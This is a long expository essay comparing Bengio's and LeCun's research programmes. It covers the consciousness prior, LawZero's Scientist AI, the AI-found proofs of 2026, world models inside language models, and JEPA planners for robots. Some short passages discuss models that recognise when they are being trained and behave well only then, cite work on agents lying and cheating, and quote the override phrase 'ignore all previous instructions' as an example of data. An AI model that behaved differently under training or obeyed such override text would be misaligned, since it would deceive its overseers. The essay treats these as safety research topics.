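An encoder F turns the observation x into a very large state h, which contains everything the agent could think about. An attention mechanism C then selects a few elements of h to form a "conscious state" c. A random input z lets C select different elements each time, for example to explore several plans.

Suppose the agent sees a pile of blocks about to topple. It can often predict whether the blocks will fall off the table, but not where each one will land. A model that predicts pixels has to predict both. Bengio's agent could attend only to the pile and the table's edge, store the thought "the blocks will fall off", and later use another network to check that prediction against what happened.

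The agent can't learn what to attend to from predictive accuracy alone, because it would choose things that are trivial to predict, such as a table staying where it is. Bengio left this problem open but suggested that the agent's reward should eventually train the attention mechanism.

### A sentence as a factor

In a 2019 revision of the paper, Bengio expressed the assumption as a sparse factor graph. The joint probability of all the high-level variables is a product of factors, each involving only a few of them:

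P(S) = f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × … / Z

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are small groups of variables, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each factor resembles a sentence. Goyal and Bengio's example is that if someone drops a ball, it will fall on the ground. Adding two more such sentences gives a small graph with five yes-or-no variables.

| Sentence | Variables in its factor |
|---|---|
| A dropped ball ends up on the ground | dropped, on the ground |
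| Rain makes the ground wet | raining, ground wet |
| A ball on wet ground gets wet | on the ground, ground wet, ball wet |

Suppose the first factor is 99 when a dropped ball is on the ground and 1 when it is anywhere else. Ignoring the other factors, a dropped ball has a 99/(99 + 1) = 99% chance of ending up on the ground. To predict whether a ball dropped in the rain will get wet, the agent combines the three factors, and never has to consider more than three variables at once.

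The savings grow quickly with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion combinations, each needing its own probability, but sixty factors with three variables each need only 480 numbers. This works only with suitable variables, since knowing three pixels rarely helps much in predicting a fourth. Bengio therefore hoped that the assumption would lead an encoder to learn the kind of concepts that people have words for.

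### Causes, modules and small changes

In his NeurIPS talk, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) combined the consciousness prior with modular networks and agents that learn by acting. He wanted to reuse learned parts in new combinations, even ones that would almost never occur in the training data. Goyal and Bengio then listed the assumptions such a system would need.

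Goyal and Bengio propose that the high-level variables should be causes and effects. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, and a model can fit the same records equally well by predicting either one from the other. But carrying a thermometer up a mountain changes the temperature it measures, while heating a house doesn't change its altitude. Goyal and Bengio point out that a learner generally needs experiments to identify the true causal graph. This is another difficulty for LeCun's hope that machines will learn mostly by watching.

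Another assumption is that when the world changes, only a few variables or mechanisms change. If someone replaces the ball with a helium balloon, the agent has to revise the first factor in the table but can keep the other two. People can often explain such a change in one sentence, which Goyal and Bengio take as a hint that this assumption is right. They also want rules to be reusable, so that the agent can apply "a hungry person looks for food" to anyone and doesn't need a separate rule for John. They admit that nobody knew at the time how to build all these assumptions into one system efficiently.

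*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) describes a network made of several small recurrent networks, or modules, with separate parameters. The modules compete to read each input. The winners, perhaps four out of six, update their states and can read information from all the modules, while the others keep their states unchanged.

In one test, the network read a short string of characters followed by a series of blanks, and then had to reproduce the string. The team trained it with 50 blanks and tested it with 200. The error in the table is zero when a network assigns a probability of 1 to every correct character.

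| Network | Error with 50 blanks | Error with 200 blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent independent mechanisms | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 0.00 | 3.56 to 4.32 |
| Transformer, the usual design for language models | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Relational memory core, with attention between memory slots | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The task suits the design because modules that ignore the blanks automatically preserve their memories. Results on handwritten digits were less clear. The researchers trained networks on images of 14 by 14 pixels and tested them on images of 24 by 24. The modular network classified 38.1% of the images correctly with four of its six modules active, 22.1% with five and 30.9% with all six, compared with 22.9% for the Transformer. Modules can therefore help a network handle changes in its input, but the benefit in this test depended on how many modules the researchers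 chose to keep active.

### Generative flow networks

An agent that reasons about causes often has several explanations to consider. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks in 2021 to sample such alternatives. The network builds an object in steps, and training makes the probability of each finished object proportional to its score.

Suppose three causal graphs could explain why the ground is wet. "Rain alone" scores 6, "rain and a sprinkler" scores 3, and "a sprinkler alone" scores 1. An ordinary RL agent that maximises its score would learn to produce the first graph every time. A generative flow network should instead produce the three graphs 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, respectively.

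To do this, it treats the scores as amounts of water flowing through a branching pipe, with 10 units entering in total. The network first chooses whether to include rain as a cause. The two graphs that include rain have scores of 6 and 3, so 9 units flow towards "yes", and the network chooses "yes" with probability 9/10. It then leaves out the sprinkler with probability 6/9, so "rain alone" has a probability of 9/10 × 6/9, or 60%. Training adjusts the flows until the amount entering each branch equals the amount leaving it and each finished graph receives its score.

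The network can learn these flows without listing every possible graph, although in large problems it only approximates the right proportions. Goyal and Bengio mention a network by Tristan Deleu and colleagues that samples causal graphs according to their probability given the data. Generative flow networks gave Bengio's programme a practical way to consider several hypotheses at once. They also partly address LeCun's complaint that normalising a complicated distribution is hopeless, at least for objects that a network can build in a manageable number of steps.

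### Where Bengio and LeCun differ

Bengio uses falling blocks to make the same point that LeCun makes with roadside leaves. Both also associate planning with System 2 and expect practice to turn slow reasoning into fast habits.

LeCun and Bengio disagree about what the abstract representation should look like. LeCun's world model predicts the effects of actions, but the numbers in its representation don't have to correspond to anything with a name. LeJEPA pushes them towards a Gaussian distribution in which every dimension is independent of the others. Bengio objects to independence as a goal because concepts such as "knife" and "fork" tend to occur together. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that dependent variables can be converted into independent ones, but say that the new variables lose their connection to words and no longer change only a few at a time. If a network could learn Bengio's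 variables, they would also make it easier for a designer to write a cost function that penalizes a low battery.

The disagreement about probabilities is smaller than it looks. Bengio notes that the logarithms of the factors add up to an energy function, so LeCun could use the same factor graph without computing the normalizing constant Z. But Bengio wants the probabilities themselves, which would also help a planner.

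LeCun puts goals inside the agent, in its cost module. In 2017 Bengio also envisioned an agent with goals, but he now wants the part that models the world to have none. This has led to a dispute with LeCun over whether AI should have goals at all.

### Scientist AI

In the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings about AI, until ChatGPT came out. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal. In the announcement, *Introducing LawZero*, he questioned whether researchers should keep imitating human intelligence, including the human capacity to pursue goals. He proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand people in the way a psychologist "can study a sociopath without acting like one".

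The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an answer of 0.05. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train it.

They would first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. A verified measurement goes in as a fact, but an opinion goes in as "this person wrote this on this date", and the Predictor has to estimate whether the opinion is true. The Predictor therefore learns to explain what people write rather than to write like them. The words "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the data only as a record that somebody wrote them.

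The Predictor can answer a question immediately, which the team compares to System 1. It can also answer with the help of a second network, the Explainer, which they compare to System 2. The Explainer proposes statements relevant to the question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over them. Suppose the question is whether a flight will be late, and the Explainer proposes "there will be a storm". If the Predictor estimates a 30% chance of a storm, an 80% chance of a delay if there is a storm, and a 10% chance of a delay if there isn't, the answer is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. Training penalises inconsistencies, so the immediate answer should also end up close to 31%.

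Training must also not depend on the consequences of the Predictor's answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. The Predictor learns only from a fixed dataset, so training never rewards it for making a prediction come true.

Any goals belong in ordinary code around the Predictor, where people can inspect them. Before releasing an answer, this code uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds the figure. The same check could block dangerous actions by other AI agents. Designers still have to decide which outcomes count as harmful.

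### LawZero's results up to late 2026

The main result is a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would be too likely to cause a specified harm despite the check:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when possible Predictors are grouped by training error, before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the upper bound is 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

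Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards harmful consequences. These arguments are plausible, but the theorem's guarantee depends on them, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the guarantee's assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. The team has listed what the data rewriting must achieve but hasn't supplied a finished algorithm for it.

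LawZero has published experiments too, but on existing language models. In one described on LawZero's research page, the researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a text, then asked it which sentence it had been reading at the time. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, dropout, is common in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to recognise that it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about models that behave well only during training, but it provides little evidence about whether Scientist AI would work.

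Funding is no longer the main obstacle. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. The organization plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

### Reasoning without the built-in structures

Goyal and Bengio wrote in 2020 that more data and computing power were "important but insufficient" without additional built-in assumptions. Language models have since learned to solve difficult problems step by step without an explicit factor graph or causal modules. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio explains that developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to produce a private "chain of thought" before answering, which helps it get the right answer when answers can be checked. He says this "looks like reasoning".

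This is strong evidence that the structures Bengio proposed aren't necessary for useful reasoning. It is weaker evidence against the consciousness prior, because a chain of thought has much in common with it. Each sentence involves only a few concepts and influences what the model writes next. Transformers also select information by attention, a mechanism he helped introduce. The training text already came in sentences, so the data may have supplied much of what he wanted to build in. Goyal and Bengio had allowed for this possibility, describing built-in assumptions as "training data in disguise" and saying that more data could make up for weak ones.

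But a right answer doesn't guarantee that the steps leading to it were true, or that the model relied on them. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether language models' probabilities are consistent in the way that Scientist AI's should be. It cites earlier findings that they break even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one. Scientist AI would assign a probability to each step and learn to make these probabilities consistent. The best remaining argument for built-in structure is therefore that it could make reasoning easier to check, rather than that machines need it to reason. LawZero has not yet shown that a Predictor trained this way can reason as well as the agents it is supposed to monitor.

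## Language models tested against LeCun's predictions

Language models learned to reason step by step without the structures that Bengio had proposed. LeCun had made more specific claims about what these models could not do, and results from 2026 test several of those claims.

In his 2022 position paper, LeCun argued that scaling would not be enough for human-level AI because language models work with tokens, which suit text but not video, and can manage only "very limited forms of reasoning". He argued that because they have no abstract latent variables, they couldn't explore several interpretations of a situation, search for a good course of action, or be given a goal on the fly. He also called their common sense "very shallow", because much of what people know about the physical world never appears in text. A year later he added an argument about errors.

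### Compounding errors

In his July 2023 talk at MIT, LeCun supposed that each token a language model produces has a probability e of being wrong. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about one in 23,000. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models could not be made factual.

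The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes errors are independent. Suppose a model misreads one question in a hundred and gets every token of that answer wrong, but makes no mistakes on the others. On average 1% of its tokens are wrong, as before, yet 99% of its answers are correct, however long they are.

In practice a model can notice a mistake and go back, but the formula also assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer for good. Suppose a model works in steps, each wrong with probability e, and a checker catches a share c of the wrong steps. The model redoes every step that the checker rejects, and the checker never rejects a correct one. The chance that an accepted step is wrong then falls from e to e(1 − c)/(1 − ec). With e = 0.01, this can greatly raise the chance of finishing a 1,000-step task without accepting a wrong step.

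| Share of errors caught | Chance that all 1,000 steps are correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

The checker's quality matters a great deal. A model that reviews its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, and so would stay near the top of the table. Running a program's tests catches more errors, and a proof checker such as Lean rejects every invalid step.

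Checking only finished answers can also work if the system can make many attempts. If each 1,000-token attempt has a one in 23,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 35% chance of including a correct one. LeCun's argument therefore applies to a system that writes one answer and can't go back to correct it, but it doesn't show that the problem can't be fixed in autoregressive models.

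### How AI agents found the proofs of autumn 2026

Agents built on language models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. If they got 1% of tokens wrong and could not correct their errors, they would almost always fail. Language models have faced even harder tests in mathematics.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found the proof.

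On September 1, OpenAI set the agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it.

Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new solution to build on. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote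 the proof in Lean and verified it in 17 hours.

The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". A model would need an error rate below one in 190 billion tokens to have a 50% chance of writing that much without a mistake. The agents didn't need such accuracy, because they were not writing one long answer in which every token had to be right.

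Anthropic describes the false starts more clearly in its account of a smaller result, a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function. An unreleased version of Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When a staff member told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of short programs, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The staff member wasn't a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement.

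In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions with three variables in each. OpenAI presented its result, along with others in harmonic analysis and quantum field theory, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human input. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models also wrote Anthropic's Lean proof, and other instances of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed version. Novaknown also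 reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced.

Much less is public about the models themselves. OpenAI describes the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof only as an internal model that is still in training and is "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Outsiders can't tell how much of its ability comes from predicting text and how much from reinforcement learning, or whether its architecture differs from that of earlier language models.

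### Which claims the results refute

The proofs refute the argument that compounding errors limit what people can build from autoregressive models. They don't refute the formula for a model that writes a single answer without checking it, but few people now use models that way for difficult work.

LeCun's claim about goals was his least accurate, and he was wrong to say "essentially impossible." OpenAI's researchers gave the agents a goal by stating a theorem in the prompt, gave opposite goals to different groups, and switched agents to a new goal partway through. None of this required a separate cost module. A theorem is an unusually precise goal, though, so these results don't show that a prompt will keep an agent within limits.

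LeCun's claim that language models can reason only in very limited ways was about the models of 2022, and it was much more accurate then. His explanation for the weakness has held up less well. He thought a model couldn't consider alternatives without abstract latent variables, but Claude considered 650 alternatives by writing them down. Text can apparently serve some of the functions he expected latent variables to serve, at least for problems that people can state in text.

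LeCun answers the point about search in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview published before the autumn proofs. He said that there is "no search in a pure LLM" (large language model). Some systems produce many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best, but he no longer counts these as pure language models. He also noted that programs and mathematical proofs suit this method because a computer can run or check them.

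This is a fair description of how the Navier–Stokes agents differ from GPT-3. Their success supports LeCun's view that hard problems require a way to propose solutions and a way to evaluate them, both of which his own design has. But the distinction defends his claim about language models by limiting it to systems that leading developers no longer rely on. The distinction is also hard to apply. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or added machinery to search through proof strategies. Any search probably took place within the text the model wrote for itself.

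LeCun's conclusion that scaling alone is not enough holds in a weak form, because developers added reinforcement learning, tools and checkers to text prediction. The stronger suggestion, that machines would need predictive representations like those a JEPA learns before they could reason well, has proved wrong for mathematics and programming.

### Symbols, robots and driving

In 2026, LeCun mainly replied that mathematics and programming are the wrong places to look for the limits of language models. In July, Dina reported him saying in Paris that the models handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams, but will not lead to real intelligence. He made a similar argument about self-driving cars and robots in Seoul, after the Navier–Stokes proof.

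LeCun had already made this point about text and video in his 2022 paper, before the proofs appeared. But in the same paper he treated weak reasoning as a separate problem, and he has largely given up that part of his case as it applies to reasoning with symbols.

Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, makes the related argument that few tasks are stated as exactly as the Navier–Stokes problem. That problem is close to ideal for agents because mathematicians had examined its statement for decades and Lean is designed to resist invalid proofs. For most other work, writing an exact specification can take more effort than doing the job. Kruer's example is chip design, where projects reportedly employ about three times as many people to specify and test a processor as to design it. The blog post also claims that models often fail on slight variations of familiar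 tasks, but gives less evidence for this.

LeCun makes a similar complaint about reliance on familiar tasks in *Learning Abstractions*. He says developers pay experts to write answers to common questions, but the training always misses a long tail of other questions, on which a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid. He contrasts this with people, who can use a mental model to plan in a situation they have never met. The autumn proofs count against a strong version of this complaint, since nobody could have trained the models on the answers. They don't show how well the models cope with unfamiliar situations where no checker can judge the result.

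The best support for LeCun's reply comes from tests of vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text. Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026). Its 2,876 short questions about pictures cover skills from reading text to visual tracking.

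The 73% is a share of the errors, and the best models made few errors. The top five of the 18 models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. These results fit LeCun's view of where the models are weakest, but they give little reason to think that a tokenised system can't learn to see.

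Compounding errors may still matter a great deal for robots. If a robot has to make 100 visual judgements in a row and each is right 97% of the time, the chance that all are right is about 5%. This calculation uses LeCun's formula and relies on the same assumptions, and a robot can often take a second look. But it has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to detect a misjudged distance, and it can't undo a collision. The compounding-error argument is therefore more persuasive for physical action than for text, which LeCun meant it to describe.

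Neither test shows that a JEPA would do better. Both measure how well models answer questions about visual input, whereas LeCun's claim is about predicting what will happen next. Support for that claim depends on the robot experiments with JEPA world models.

### Looking for world models inside language models

LeCun's critics can also reply that a good language model already contains a world model, even though nobody designed one into it. The best-known early evidence is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained this small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without including the rules or any picture of the board. The moves it learned to propose were almost always legal.

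The team then trained a second network, called a probe, to infer the discs' positions from the first network's internal activity. It got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with 26.2% when it read from an untrained copy of the model. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the team also changed the internal activity to represent a different board. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that the model was using the representation.

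This is good evidence against the idea that such models learn only which words or moves tend to occur together. But a record of the current board is only part of a world model in LeCun's sense, which must also predict how an action will change the state. Othello is also a small world in which the moves fully determine the position.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed stricter tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. If two taxi routes end at the same corner, heading the same way to the same destination, a model with a correct map should allow the same turns after both. If they end at different corners, it should tell the routes apart. The researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed a legal next turn, but did badly on these tests. The researchers also reconstructed the map that would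 best explain the models' directions, and it included streets that couldn't exist.

Because of the faulty map, the models trained on efficient routes often failed to reach the destination when the researchers forced them to take detours. A model trained on random routes coped better, probably because it had learned about more of the city. Klindt and colleagues similarly recommended near-random exploration for JEPAs.

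In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the orbits of planets. It learned to extend the orbits accurately, but it didn't learn the law of gravity behind them. When they trained it further to estimate the forces on the planets, the law that best fit its estimates made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

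These experiments show that accurate next-token prediction is weak evidence for a coherent world model. This undermines the scaling argument that Sutskever made in 2023, at least for prediction that is good but not perfect. The same problem applies to LeCun's approach, because a JEPA can also predict well without a coherent world model. The experiments used small models trained on one kind of data, so they don't show what a leading model of 2026 contains.

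### What a competent agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. This holds regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

In the theorem, a goal can be a series of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such series. The agent's failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent reaches a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

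In the proof, a researcher gives the agent a series of either-or goals and observes what it does. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. In a simplified version of the method, the agent succeeds if it turns left and the door then opens at most k times in ten presses, or if it turns right and the door then opens more than k times. A good agent turns right when k is 6, because that has a 65% chance of success, and left when k is 7, because that has a 62% chance. From the value of k at which the agent switches, the researcher can infer that the door opens on about 70% of presses, without asking the agent for a prediction.

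If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an event has a probability of 0.5 and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals that long must have a fairly accurate model, because its error is at most 0.07.

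The theorem guarantees less about rare events. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand times, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0047. That is almost five times the true probability, so the agent may not have learned about the accident at all. This matters for safety because designers would often want a world model to foresee rare accidents.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. It can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. This may help explain the taxi results, where models could choose the next turn well with a poor map but struggled when a detour forced them to find a new route.

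The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state and doesn't act at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed the last two assumptions and showed that less capable agents must also contain a model.

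Real agents tend to do well on some goals and fail completely on others, which violates the condition on δ. Richens and colleagues tested agents that all failed completely on at least some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The team could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The environment was tiny, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work in a kitchen.

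The theorem supports LeCun's belief that general intelligence requires a world model, and Richens and colleagues cite his design as one way to build such a model directly. The theorem also weakens his case against language models, because an agent could acquire the necessary model without a separate module for it. The remaining argument for his design is about efficiency and control. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the agent's policy contains a world model, but don't show that the agent uses it to plan.

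Whether a language-model agent contains a world model therefore depends on what it can do. The agents of 2026 can pursue long series of subgoals in mathematics and programming, so they probably have good models of how proofs and programs behave. They have not shown comparable range in kitchens or on roads, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a good model of either. Designers who want to attach an objective to an agent's world model must first extract the model from the agent's behaviour or weights. The proof's method requires them to list the possible states in advance, which is easy for a board game but not for a kitchen.

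## Planning in representation space: the experiments

LeCun's design avoids the extraction problem because its planner uses a separate world model trained for the purpose. Since 2024, LeCun and his collaborators have tested whether such models are good enough to control robots. In most of these experiments, the cost is the distance between the representations of a predicted state and a picture of the goal. These experiments therefore test the world model and the planner, but not intrinsic costs or guardrails.

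### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a world model in two stages. First, an encoder with up to a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the representations of hidden parts, as the original V-JEPA had. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video from Droid, a public collection. Seven numbers describe each action as a change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for tasks or rewards. This two-stage training is close to LeCun's plan that machines learn mostly by watching, with a little learning from action.

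To use the model, called V-JEPA 2-AC, someone gives the robot a picture of the goal. The planner looks for the actions a that minimise

E(a) = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖

where z is the representation of the current image, s is the state of the gripper, P is the predicted representation after the actions, and the bars add up the absolute differences.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method to search by trial and error inside the model. If the gripper needs to move 10 centimetres to the right, the planner might first draw moves of −8, −3, 2, 6 and 9 centimetres from a bell curve centred on 0. The model predicts that the moves of 6 and 9 centimetres will end closest to the goal, so the planner draws the next moves from a narrower curve centred on their average, 7.5. In the experiments, the planner tried 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. The robot then carried out one action, took a new picture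 and planned again.

Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two labs that don't appear in the training data, running ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained on over a million robot recordings and then on all of Droid.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
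| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The robot succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it in a separate test, even though placing it requires grasping it. With so few trials, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the lead over Octo on most tasks is too large to be luck.

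For the last two tasks, people also gave the robot three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The robot worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. LeCun gives the configurator the job of finding such subgoals.

The team also built a planner around Cosmos, a video-generation model trained on 20 million hours of video. Both planners used the same arm, chip and search method.

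| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per round | 800 | 80 |
| Time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC checked ten times as many candidates in a fifteenth of the time, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. Planning an 18-step task takes V-JEPA 2-AC just under five minutes at 16 seconds per action, and Cosmos more than an hour at 4 minutes per action. The comparison is strong evidence that searching is faster without pixels, but weaker evidence that Cosmos's predictions were worse, because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from. Assran and colleagues also knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so there was little experience in adapting it.

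### What makes planning succeed

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper co-authored by LeCun, used DINOv2, an encoder that others had already trained on unlabelled images. The team trained a predictor to learn how actions change the encoder's output, using recordings of each environment without rewards. They then tested the planner on 50 pairs of starting states and goal pictures in each of four simulated tasks, including Push-T, in which the agent has to push a T-shaped block into position.

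| Model | Maze | Wall with a door | Robot arm | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table seems to favour LeCun's side, since DreamerV3 and IRIS learn by reconstructing images, but Zhou and colleagues trained all the rivals without the rewards they normally also learn from. They attribute TD-MPC2's failure to the missing rewards. The comparison is fair for an agent that doesn't know its future tasks, but it doesn't show how well the rivals do in the setting they were designed for. DINO-WM also had an encoder trained on about 142 million images, while the others learned from the recordings alone.

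DINOv2 can describe an image with one vector or with a separate vector for each small patch. The planner succeeded on Push-T 90% of the time with patch vectors but 44% with a single vector, probably because the single vector didn't preserve the exact positions of objects. When the planner had to push shapes that weren't in the training data, it succeeded only 34% of the time, although no rival exceeded 18%.

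Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, varied the parts of such systems one at a time. LeCun is a co-author, but several of the results are awkward for him.

- Encoders trained on still images did better than V-JEPA's video encoders. The team thinks this is because the image encoders separate objects more sharply.
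- Planning by gradients, LeCun's preferred method, worked well on simple reaching tasks but badly in mazes, where it got stuck. Random search with the cross-entropy method was the best choice overall.
- Larger networks improved planning on real robot data but not in simple simulations.
- Models that could predict many steps accurately still didn't always plan well.

The study also shows that LeCun's argument about compounding errors applies to his own planners. These models predict one step, feed the prediction back in and predict the next, much as a language model does with tokens. Suppose each step adds an error of δ and multiplies the existing error by up to Λ. After H steps the total can reach

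δ (1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λ^(H−1))

With δ = 1 and Λ = 1.2, this is about 7 after 5 steps and about 470 after 25. Replanning helps because each new camera image replaces the predicted state with an observed one. Training the model on its own predictions also helps because it makes Λ smaller, although it makes δ larger. Terver and colleagues got the best results by training on two steps in simulations and six on robot data.

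They combined the best choices into a new system, which beat DINO-WM on all eight of their tests. It also beat V-JEPA 2-AC, which they had retrained after fixing a bug, on two tests out of three. On the third, placing objects in a simulated kitchen, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 33.1% of the time and the new system 30.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. These low success rates show how much harder the task becomes when the robot and its surroundings differ from the training data.

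### LeWorldModel

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC avoid collapse by freezing an encoder that has already learned to see. In March 2026, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained the encoder and predictor together from scratch. The training objective has only two terms:

Loss = prediction error + 0.1 × SIGReg

SIGReg is the term from LeJEPA that prevents collapse. PLDM, an earlier system by Sobal and colleagues that also learned from scratch, needed seven terms. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one chip in a few hours. It represents each image as a single vector of 192 numbers, so planning takes less than a second and is up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM.

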